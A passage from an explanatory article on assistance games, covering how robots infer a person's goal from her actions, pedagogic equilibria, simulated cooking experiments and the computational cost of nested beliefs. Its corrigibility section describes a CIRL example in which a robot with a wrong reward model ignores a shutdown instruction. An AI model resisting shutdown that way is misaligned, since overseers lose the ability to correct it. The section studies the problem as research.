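5. Otherwise, return the list of goals and their actions. The robot looks up her action in the list, reads off the goal and does what a robot that knew the goal would do.

The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in the block game. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, this is as efficient as solving the task with the goal known. For tasks with more moves to come, the rewards in step 3 must include future rewards, so the designer must first plan the rest of the task for each goal as if it were known. When the check fails, the algorithm returns no policy.

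### Where the signal comes from

Step 2 needs the imagined robot to be noisy. Suppose she imagines a literal robot that never slips, with the prior still at 0.2. It answers side with top and top with side, so she gets 0 either way if she wants A and 2 either way if she wants L. She has no reason to prefer either move, so she may as well choose at random. If she does, the pragmatic robot learns nothing from her move, keeps its probability of 0.2 and builds L.

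For any prior below 1/3, the literal human and a literal robot that never slips are already in equilibrium. Neither can improve on their policy given the other's, although together they could average 2 instead of 1.6. Games of this kind normally have several equilibria. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) gives the example of a speaker and a listener who could succeed by calling a blue object "blue" and a purple one "purple", but equally by calling the blue one "purple" and the purple one "green". A common way to choose among the equilibria is to start from the literal meanings and reason upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly compare the starting point of their own method, what a person would do alone, to a Schelling focal point, such as noon as the obvious time to meet when nobody has named one. In the block game, though, without noise, reasoning upwards from the literal meanings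 never leaves the poorer equilibrium.

The amount of noise matters too. This table varies the β of the robot she imagines, and keeps the prior at 0.2 and her own β at 5. A higher β means fewer slips.

| β of the imagined robot | How much better side is if she wants A | How much better top is if she wants L | Pragmatic robot's probability of A after a side block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
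| 1 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

Both signals fade as the slips disappear. The signal for L also fades at the other extreme, where the imagined robot replies almost at random and her move hardly affects what it does. Of these five settings, only β = 1 raises the pragmatic robot's belief above one half. With the other four, it builds L after a side block, as the literal robot does.

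Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, for a prior below 1/3, both advantages shrink like e^(−κβ) as the imagined robot's β grows, where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b). To make up for this, the human's own β has to grow faster than e^(κβ). At a prior of 0.2, for the pragmatic robot to pass one half, her β must be about 20 if she imagines a robot with β = 5, and about 545 if she imagines one with β = 10. For priors of 1/3 and above, her β doesn't need to grow in this way.

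Their theorem still holds because it assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small. Real people don't, and even β = 5 is a generous estimate of their rationality, since a person building alone with that value would place a plainly wrong block only about once in 22,000 tries. Suppose the robot starts out 99% sure of L and she imagines a robot with β = 1. If she wants L, a top block is then only 0.017 better than a side block. With her own β at 5, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's probability of A from 0.01 to 0.019, which is no better than the literal robot's maximum of 0.0198. She would need a β of about 270 for the robot to build A. A perfectly rational person can get her shape from any starting belief, but this result is weakest where the robot is most confidently wrong. The designer can also set β = 1 in the robot's calculations, but the person may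 imagine something else. If she expects a nearly faultless robot, she has little reason to start with the top block when she wants L.

The dependence on noise comes from assuming that she cares only about what the robot does. Models of conversation usually assume that a speaker cares about what the listener believes. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) studies one of these, the Rational Speech Act model. In it, the speaker scores a word by the logarithm of the probability it leads the listener to give to her meaning, minus the cost of saying it. In the blocks example, a person who wants L scores a top block at log 1 and a side block at log 2/3, so she prefers the top even if the robot never slips. If those scores are multiplied by a strength of 5, a side block takes the pragmatic robot from 0.2 to 0.68.

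Some evidence suggests that people draw inferences of this kind. In an online experiment by Vogel and colleagues, participants saw three pictures, one with only a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat, and had to say which one a speaker meant by "glasses". The word fits two pictures, but a speaker who meant the one with the hat could have said "hat". No single word picks out the one with glasses and a moustache, so that is probably the one the speaker meant. Similarly, a person who wants L can put her block on top, but a person who wants A has no unambiguous move. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the standard model fitted the answers best after one round of reasoning, with a correlation of 0.98, and fitted worse after many more rounds. The participants were in the robot's position, interpreting words. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validate their method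 by computing the two robots' beliefs over a range of priors and values of β, with no human participants, so whether people would place blocks this way for a robot is untested.

### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot "short-term incorrigible" when its prior for A is below 1/3. They call the pragmatic robot one-step corrigible because, whatever it initially believes, the human can make a move that gets her the shape she wants. The abstract of Lazarski's Princeton senior thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), an earlier version of this work, describes a corrigible robot as "responsive to correction and one step from alignment".

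"Corrigible" usually means something broader. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk, helped introduce the term. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators consider a corrective intervention, despite the incentives that rational agents have to resist being shut down or modified. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the four original requirements. The system should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The block game has no off switch, no safety measure and no way for the robot to deceive anyone, so it can't show whether a pragmatic robot would let someone stop it.

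The block game measures whether she can get the result she wants, which is different from whether the robot accepts correction. Nayebi proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that the two are logically independent. A system can shut down whenever asked and still do harm on average, or ignore the shutdown button and still do good on average.

The guarantee also assumes that what she wants is on the robot's list. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the robot can fail to shut down if its model of her reward is wrong. In one game, a programming error gives the robot a reward function with a flipped sign 10% of the time. In half of those cases, it ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The average loss is 2.5, but she can gain at most 2, so no policy of hers makes the game worth playing. Hard-coding the robot to stop when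 told raises her best average payoff to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where she can tell it to stop.

The same problem can arise with blocks. Suppose she wants a tower four blocks high. She puts the third block on top, and the pragmatic robot, which knows only the goals A and L, concludes that she wants L and puts the last block at the side. No move she makes can get her the tower. In the limit where the theorem holds, the robot also assigns probability 1 to L, and under Bayes' rule nothing she does next can lower it.

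## When teaching and interpretation fit each other

In the block game, the pragmatic robot reaches its interpretation by reasoning upwards from a model of a person who builds alone. An assistance game also allows a shorter method, in which one planner chooses the person's and the robot's policies together, so that her teaching and its interpretation fit each other from the start.

### A planner who sees only what both players see

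The idea comes from control engineering, where several controllers with different sensors have to work as a team. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) starts with two controllers that each see a shared yes-or-no signal and a private one, and each choose between two actions. A controller's policy has to name an action for each of the four possible signal combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies per controller and 256 pairs to compare.

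We can now add an imaginary coordinator that sees only the shared signal. For each value of that signal, it gives each controller a *prescription*, a rule that turns the private signal into an action. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal and 32 in all. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every pair of policies corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so this shortcut loses nothing. The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because it uses only shared information and each controller can work out alone what it would have prescribed.

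In an assistance game, the shared information is everything both players have observed, and the only private information is θ, which the person knows. The coordinator therefore gives the person a rule, such as "side if you want A, top if you want L", and the robot an action. The coordinator doesn't know θ, but it knows which rule it gave her, so it can update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule when she moves. The robot has the same information as the coordinator, so it reaches the same belief.

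With a prior of 0.2 for shape A, the coordinator has four rules to compare in the block game:

| If she wants A | If she wants L | Probability of A after a side block | Average reward with the robot's best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Side | Top | 1 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 1.6 |
| Top | Top | She never plays it | 1.6 |

Depending on the rule, the same side block leaves the robot's belief at 0.2, raises it to 1 or lowers it to 0. The coordinator picks the rule that earns 2. It doesn't need to model a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the pragmatic robot's conclusions depended heavily on how often the modelled robot made them. But both players must have agreed on the rule beforehand.

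That agreement also ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs. She knows the prior and the rule, and she has seen the same moves as the robot, so she can calculate the robot's belief exactly. Her estimate b_H(b_R) therefore equals b_R. The robot knows this, and she knows that it does, so every further level of belief is also b_R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this argument to prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief. They find it by solving a POMDP whose hidden state is the world state together with θ. When team members each see different things, they must in general track beliefs about each other's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as the reason such teams' problems take far more computation to solve.

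The proof relies on these assumptions, and an ordinary household could break any of them:

- Both players start from the same probabilities over objectives, and each knows that the other does.
- Both see the state of the world and each other's actions in full. When the arm reached for the end of the row and stopped, the person may have been looking away.
- Her objective is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, and it stays fixed. A camera that filmed her without her noticing gives the robot a secret of its own.
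- They settle on both policies before she learns what she wants. She then knows how the robot will interpret each move, and it knows what she would do under each objective.
- Both carry out what they agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program a person in this way, though they think the calculated policies might help to train people as teachers.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the robot's new belief depends on the human's whole policy, not only on the move it saw. The shared prior and the full view of each other's moves are therefore not enough without the agreement.

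The theorem guarantees that *some* optimal pair can ignore everything except the state and the belief, but not that a robot working with a particular person can do so. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one controller's policy uses the whole shared history, the other may need the whole history to predict it. Suppose a person stops trusting the arm once it has knocked over a block, and does everything herself for the rest of the afternoon. Two afternoons could lead to the same stack and the same belief about her objective, yet the arm should plan differently depending on whether it knocked over a block earlier.

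### A lesson that neither side wants to change

In the office-supplies example, a person makes two items and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her best reply to a robot that treats her as a lone expert is to make one of each whenever θ, the value of a paperclip, is between 41/92 and 51/92. If the robot learns this policy, its own best reply may change, and hers could then change again.

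The robot has no reason to change its replies. If the human makes two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so 90 staples are worth about 70 on average, while 50 of each kind are worth 50. If she makes one of each, the average is 0.5, so 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind only 45. Since the robot's replies stay the same, her policy is still the best response to them. Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of policies that are best responses to each other a *pedagogic equilibrium*.

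It isn't enough for the fit to hold on one side. Suppose that she makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and that the robot knows this. Its best replies are still the same, so it interprets her correctly. But at θ = 0.35 she gets 51 by making one of each, when two staples and the robot's ninety would have given her 59.8. She is teaching too much. Averaged over all values of θ, the totals are:

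| When she makes one of each | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Only at θ = 0.5, like a lone expert | 69.00 |
| Between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |

If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be 69.28, so good teaching recovers nearly all of what is lost to the robot's ignorance. But that loss is small in this example. Only someone who is almost indifferent between paperclips and staples gains noticeably from teaching, by up to 5, and teaching too broadly is worse than not teaching at all.

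The gains were larger in a simulation where a robot learned from a simulated person's routes through a grid. Hadfield-Menell reports how much reward the robot lost by acting on the objective it had inferred. With three features to learn about, the average loss fell from 11.3 after expert routes to 0.2 after informative ones. With ten features, it fell from 16.1 to 4.3. The informative routes were only approximately the best replies to a robot that ran IRL, and nobody computed an equilibrium.

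The robot's assumption about the person's rationality mattered there too. A setting much like β controlled how close to optimal the robot expected her route to be, and the robot's loss was lowest at a middle value. If the setting is very low, the robot learns nothing, because it thinks she moves at random. If it is very high, the robot expects exactly the same route for many objectives, so she has no way to show which one is hers.

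### Teacher and learner as a fixed point

Models of human teaching arrive at the same kind of mutual fit without assuming any agreement in advance. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, consider a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis h and chooses examples d to show a learner. They describe the pair by two equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

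P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to believe h, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows she comes closer to picking only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the likelihood. Each equation depends on the other's result, so a solution is a *fixed point*, a pair of distributions that both equations leave unchanged. One way to find it is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, then what a teacher facing that learner would choose, and repeat until nothing changes.

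Their appendix has a small version that can be worked out by hand. A hidden line covers one, two or three neighbouring positions in a row of three, which makes six possible lines. The teacher reveals two positions and says whether the line covers each. If the line covers positions 1 and 2, she has three true examples to choose from, and each also fits one other line. For example, if she shows that position 1 is covered and position 3 is not, the line might cover position 1 alone.

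A learner who thinks the teacher picks examples at random gives each of these two lines a probability of 0.5. But a teacher who means position 1 alone has better examples. She could show that position 1 is covered and position 2 is not, or that positions 2 and 3 are both uncovered, and either example fits only that line. A teacher who takes the learner's reaction into account therefore shows the ambiguous example with probability 0.2 if she means position 1 alone, and with probability 1/3 if she means positions 1 and 2, because she then has no better example. For a learner who expects this, the probability of positions 1 and 2 rises to (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.2) = 0.625. After another round of this reasoning it is 0.69, then 0.74, and it slowly approaches 1. Across all six lines, the average probability that the learner gives to the correct one rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

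There is another fixed point. If the reasoning starts with a teacher who never reveals either end of the row for a line covering two positions, the same example comes to mean "position 1 alone" with certainty. The two equations still hold, and the average is again 5/6. Shafto and colleagues say that there are several solutions in general, and that choosing a starting distribution for the teacher picks out one of them. They start from random true examples because that is how one would describe data that nobody had selected.

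Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In one, 18 students each saw a rectangle on a board and chose points to help someone else find it, while the computer marked each point as inside or outside. When they chose two points, 87% of those inside the rectangle were in its corners, after adjusting for area. Of the points outside it, 97% were in the band nearest its edge. Other students drew the rectangle from two points. When both points were inside, students who believed a teacher had chosen them drew the rectangle with the points near its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The researchers concede that learners who assumed the points were picked at random from inside the rectangle would also have drawn it fairly tightly.

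Another experiment separates the two explanations better. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards showing lines of different lengths and picked three to teach someone about the lengths. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, whereas a random draw would usually give three medium ones. The experimenters then showed sets of three cards to 84 other people. They told some that a teacher had picked the cards and others that they were drawn at random, whether or not this was true. People who believed a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths as belonging to the category.

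In the last experiment, 86 students worked with three variables that could switch each other on. Those who taught chose two switches to flip so that a learner could work out which variable caused which. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97 for the three causal structures. Learners again drew stronger conclusions when they thought a teacher had chosen the evidence, but those who had taught first showed all four of the predicted effects, while those who had not showed only two. The rectangle experiment had a similar gap. Shafto and colleagues suggest that someone who has just taught may remember which examples go with which idea and so not have to repeat the reasoning. They also stress that their equations describe the result of the reasoning, which people may reach without explicit recursion.

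This is encouraging for robot designers, because a person could teach well without consciously thinking about what the robot thinks she thinks. But each participant taught or learned from an absent human in a single exchange, and the teachers' only aim was to teach.

### Four equations for a person and a robot

Someone cooking with a robot mostly wants dinner, and cares what the robot believes only because its beliefs affect the cooking. Fisac and colleagues keep the idea of a fixed point but replace the teacher's goal with the reward the pair can expect together. The person then teaches the robot only as much as makes it more useful to her.

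In each turn of their model, the robot acts first and the person sees its action before choosing hers, because people can usually tell what a robot is doing once it starts to move. They assume that she can calculate the robot's belief or infer it from what the robot does, and they treat her errors about it as extra noise in her choices. Let Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b_R, the person now takes action a_H and the robot a_R, and she wants θ.

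Her policy is the Boltzmann rule applied to this Q:

π_H(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

In the literal model, Q was the reward she could expect by acting sensibly on her own. Here Q also depends on the robot's belief, so she can value an action for what it would teach the robot.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her policy as the likelihood:

b_R′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) · b_R(θ)

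The robot never slips. It picks the action that is best on average over what she might want and how she might respond:

π_R(s, b_R) = the a_R that maximizes Σ b_R(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) · Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ)

where the sum runs over all θ and a_H. Because Q looks ahead to later beliefs, the robot also takes into account what its action would give her the chance to reveal.

The last equation is a Bellman recursion, which defines the value of acting now by the value of the next turn:

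Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b_R′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

The primes mark the next turn, when both players again follow their policies. E is the average over how the world might change and what she might do.

This problem differs from an ordinary POMDP in how the belief changes. In an ordinary POMDP, a robot lost in an office building knows in advance how likely it is to see a door from each place. Here the observation is the human's action, and its probability under each objective depends on Q. But Q depends on what the robot will do with its new belief, and the new belief depends on how probable the action was. So the belief update rule and the value function have to be solved together. Fisac and colleagues do this by working backwards from the last turn, where Q is just the reward. On each earlier turn, the later values are already known, so they only need to find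 a Q and an update rule that are consistent with each other.

The block game gives an example of such a solution. The human is about to place her block, the robot will place the last one, and the robot's probability that she wants A is 0.2. Suppose the robot will answer a side block with a side block. If she wants A, playing side earns 2 and playing top earns 0, and if she wants L, the payoffs are reversed. With β = 5 she almost never plays the wrong block, so a side block raises the robot's probability of A from 0.2 to 0.9998. The robot's best reply is then a side block, which is consistent with the supposition.

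The four equations also hold in the poorer equilibrium of the block game, where the robot builds L whatever the human does and learns nothing from her move. This equilibrium averages 1.6, while the informative solution averages almost exactly 2.

The informative solution tolerates a lot of human error once both players are using it. The robot answers her side block with another as long as β is above ½ · ln((1 − b)/b), where b is its prior for A. This threshold is about 0.7 for a prior of 0.2 and only 2.3 for a prior of 0.01. With the robot that reasoned upwards from an imagined literal robot, her β had to be about 270 for the prior of 0.01. The threshold is lower here because she can rely on the robot to follow her lead, so she loses 2 if she makes a wrong move. If she expects an imagined robot to build L almost regardless of her move, the right move is hardly better than the wrong one. This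 tolerance for error depends on her knowing which of the two solutions the robot is using.

### Soup or salad

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues tested their equations in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, where a person and a robot prepare spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person can't finish the meal alone. They are rewarded only if they cook the recipe she has in mind, and she can't tell the robot which one that is.

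In the simplest case there are two recipes. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn, she does nothing. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, still believes she wants salad, since a person making salad might be leaving the spinach to the robot. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that she wants soup and purées the tomatoes. Her actions are the same in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot completes the recipe.

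They then ran the game with four recipes that the robot considered equally likely at the start. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one:

| Simulated person | Lone expert with literal robot | Pedagogic human with pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the person acts so erratically that neither approach helps much. At β = 2.5, a human and robot whose teaching and interpretation fit each other do about as well as a literal robot paired with a person who never makes a mistake. Even with that person, the literal robot gets the recipe wrong 29% of the time.

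These figures are the best case for the method. They come from simulations with no human participants. The simulated person chooses her actions using the same equations and the same β that the robot uses to interpret them, and she always knows what the robot believes. Each comparison changes both players at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

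### Red buttons and blue buttons

The block game had a good solution and a poor one. Other games have several equally good solutions that contradict each other. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to get a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. She can press the button that matches the object she wants or the one that doesn't, and either works as long as the robot interprets the buttons by the same rule. She should swap the colours if she expects the robot to, and the robot should swap them if she does.

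Two players who both behave optimally can therefore still fail completely if each has a different solution in mind. Even a coordinator could not help unless the players had agreed beforehand which solution to use. Suppose each player independently matches the colours with probability 0.9 and swaps them otherwise. They then understand each other with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If each matched the colours with probability 0.5, they would do no better than chance.

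Hadfield-Menell constructs a case in which the signal is an ordinary-looking route. A person demonstrates routes through a landscape where lava plays no part, so her practice reward is the same whether she likes lava or hates it, and several routes tie for best. Later, the robot has to choose between a landscape with lava and one without. If she picks among the best routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and can do no better than guess. Neither can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, though a poor one. She could instead use one of the best routes to mean "I like lava" and another to mean "I hate it". If the robot uses the same code, it always chooses correctly, and the reversed code would work equally well. But if she uses one code and the robot the other, it always chooses wrongly, which is worse than guessing.

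People facing choices like these tend to settle on a focal point, and matching the colours is an obvious one. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to take such preferences into account to work well with people. They cite the teaching experiments as evidence that people are good at finding these equilibria, but those experiments posed an easier problem. In the rectangle game, the computer labelled every point truthfully, so no teacher could use a point outside the rectangle to mean "inside". The blocks also offer some protection against swapped codes, because each block becomes part of the shape, and someone who wants A and starts with a top block has already spoiled the shape. Buttons and equally good routes have no such constraint, so a swapped code works just as well as long as both players use it.

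The equations also assume that the convention is already settled, and the robot has no way to learn that she is using a different one. If she presses blue, gets the red object and puts it back, the robot can conclude that she wanted the blue object and pressed the wrong button. The next time she presses blue, it will bring her the red object again.

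## What nested beliefs cost to compute

A robot that shares a convention with a person still has to calculate what to do, and each level of belief makes the calculation larger. Suppose the person might have any of three objectives and the robot rounds its probabilities to tenths. The robot's belief about her objective, b_R, can then take 66 values, the number of ways to divide ten tenths among three objectives. Her estimate of that belief, b_H(b_R), is a probability distribution over those 66 values, and if it is also rounded to tenths, it can take 828,931,106,355 values. The robot's belief about her estimate has to assign a probability to each of them.

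The robot can shorten the list by assuming that the human always has one definite guess about what the robot believes. There are only 66 possible guesses, which makes 198 combinations with the three objectives. A computer can update 198 probabilities almost instantly.

Choosing an action takes more computation, because the robot has to consider everything it might observe later and how it would respond. A *conditional plan* names an action for now and, for each thing the robot might observe, another plan to follow. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans of one step, 2 × 2² = 8 plans of two steps, 2 × 8² = 128 plans of three steps, and more than two billion plans of five steps.

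Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use the established terms *curse of dimensionality* for the size of the belief and *curse of history* for the growth in possible futures. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) adds a *curse of nested reasoning*. To predict the person, the robot has to solve her planning problem, which contains a simpler version of the robot's own. Both of the other curses apply again at each level.

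### What is provably hard

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. They usually consider a problem manageable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

Planning for a single agent that can't see everything is probably already outside that class. POMDPs with a finite horizon, in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, are PSPACE-complete if the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. With an infinite horizon, POMDPs are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case exactly.

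With several agents, the problem gets harder even if they all want the same thing. In a *decentralised POMDP*, the agents share a reward but each sees only its own observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a proof that these problems are NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time.

An I-POMDP stops the nesting at a chosen level l, and at the bottom each model of the other agent is an ordinary POMDP. Solving that POMDP gives probabilities for the agent's actions, so the problem one level up becomes an ordinary POMDP too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that if the robot considers at most M models at each level, it has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. The problem is therefore PSPACE-hard for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones, as it is for a single agent. But at level 3, ten models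 per level give about a thousand POMDPs, and 198 models per level give nearly eight million.

Unlimited nesting is not computable. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that one could list all computer programs one after another, while the possible types of agent form a larger infinity, so many types correspond to no program. Self-reference also rules out a program that correctly predicts every opponent a computer can simulate, because an opponent could run that program on itself, see the prediction and do something else. The same kind of argument shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The robot can still approximate the infinite chain of beliefs as closely as its designer likes.

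In an assistance game whose players have agreed on their policies, the infinite chain costs nothing, because every level of it equals b_R.

### The saving from cooperation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the assistance game to a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator. In a general decentralised POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state has to include everything each agent has privately seen. With three possible observations per step, each agent has 59,049 possible histories after ten steps. In an assistance game, the hidden state includes only the world state and the objective, so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states.

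The number of actions is still a problem. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule that assigns the person an action for each objective. There are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules, so the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients, where each player can prepare either one or do nothing, the coordinator has 3³ × 3 = 81 actions if there are three possible recipes, 2,187 if there are six, and more than ten billion if there are twenty.

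Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the planner never has to search through these rules. Let a state s consist of the visible world and the objective θ, and let a plan σ consist of the robot's next action a_R and a function v that gives the robot's following plan for each move she might make. The value α_σ(s) is the total reward the pair can expect from state s if the robot follows σ. The planner works backwards from the last turn, so it already knows the values of all the later plans. It then calculates how good each of her moves is under this plan:

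Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

Here T is the probability of reaching state s′, and α_v(a_H) is the value of the plan that the robot would follow after a_H. She knows the world, her objective and the plan, so she can make the same calculation and choose the best move. The plan's value is therefore

α_σ(s) = r(s) + γ · max Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

where the maximum is over her moves a_H.

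This does not make the plan worse, because once the plan has fixed the robot's replies, the move that the human's rule assigns to one objective has no effect on the reward under any other. The planner can therefore choose her move for each objective separately, comparing |A_H| moves for each of |Θ| objectives instead of |A_H|^|Θ| complete rules. The coordinator then has only |A_R| actions to choose from. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal when the human is perfectly rational.

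In the block game, for example, the robot's plan gives a reply to each of the human's two moves. The robot's probability for shape A, which needs both blocks at the side, is again 0.2.

| Reply to a side block | Reply to a top block | Value if she wants A | Value if she wants L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Side | Top | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Top | Top | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

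Each value is what she earns from the better of her two moves. In the first row, she plays side if she wants A and top if she wants L, earning 2 either way. The robot's belief is used only in the last column, to weight the two values. The best plan is for the robot to answer side whatever she does. The saving is small with two shapes, but with ten, each row would take twenty comparisons, whereas the coordinator would have to evaluate 1,024 rules.

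This also removes the circularity in the equations of Fisac and colleagues, because a plan maps her move directly to the robot's reply, with no belief in between. Malik and colleagues can also replace the maximum with an average over the moves of a person who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each move depends only on the Q values, as it does under the Boltzmann rule.

They timed the method on the cooking game with two ingredients:

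| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified method was about 3,500 times faster with three recipes. When the researchers added a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

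Adding ingredients slowed both methods much more than adding recipes did. The robot observes the person's moves, so its plan needs a branch for each possible move. If the robot and the person have three moves each, there are 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans. With four moves each, there are more than four trillion three-step plans before the planner discards those that are never best.

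The modified update also works inside approximate planners. *Point-based value iteration* computes values only at a sample of beliefs, and Malik and colleagues prove a bound on its error that shrinks as the sample becomes denser. With five ingredients and an hour to run, the standard version found a plan with a value of zero, while the modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients. In a tree search limited to 30,000 simulated games, with four ingredients and four recipes, the modified version scored 0.63 on average and the standard one 0.43, though the scores varied widely.

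Computing time also limited how the researchers could test the method on people. In a pilot study, twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic one that interpreted their moves as teaching and one that did not. Every task lasted only two turns, because the researchers wanted to compare optimal robots and could solve longer tasks only approximately. The pragmatic robot did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, but many said they behaved the same way with both.

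### What stays hard in a single round

Malik and colleagues removed the part of the computation that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but the part that grows exponentially with the number of the human's moves remains.

Suppose a person wants one of a hundred tools and can press one of ten buttons, which do nothing except send the robot a signal. The robot then brings one of a hundred boxes, each containing several tools, and the pair scores 1 if the box contains the tool she wants. The pair's best strategy is to choose ten boxes that together contain as many different tools as possible and assign one button to each box. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten boxes out of a hundred.

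This is the *maximum coverage* problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it to prove that, even in one-round assistance games, it is NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. This holds even when every reward is 0 or 1 and the planner is given the probability of each objective.

They also show that 63% is achievable. Once the robot's replies are fixed, the person picks whichever move works best for her objective, so the planner only has to choose the replies. The replies have diminishing returns. For example, a box of five tools adds less if another button already brings two of them. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and efficient methods can approximately maximize them. For the boxes, one such method is to keep adding whichever box contains the most tools not yet covered.

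Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's one-round algorithm doesn't contradict this hardness result, because it works only when each objective has its own move.

### Simplifying the model of the person

For longer or larger problems, designers usually save computation by simplifying the robot's model of the person, most commonly by limiting the depth of nesting. Each level left out divides the number of POMDPs by about M, but the lowest-level model represents the other agent only as noise in the environment.

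Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use the tiger game to show what an agent loses by treating the other player as noise. In this game, the tiger may move if anyone opens a door. The agent assumes that each door opens at random one time in ten, so it learns less from two growls on the same side, because the tiger could have moved between them. It also can't learn how the other player behaves, however long they play.

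Stopping the recursion early doesn't always reduce performance. In one simulation by Malik and colleagues, with three ingredients and four recipes, the simulated person was a perfectly rational teacher. A literal robot that expected a perfectly rational expert working alone cooked the right meal every time, so the pragmatic robot could do no better. But a literal robot that expected a lone expert who sometimes made mistakes succeeded only 75% of the time with the same teacher, so the details of the simple model matter.

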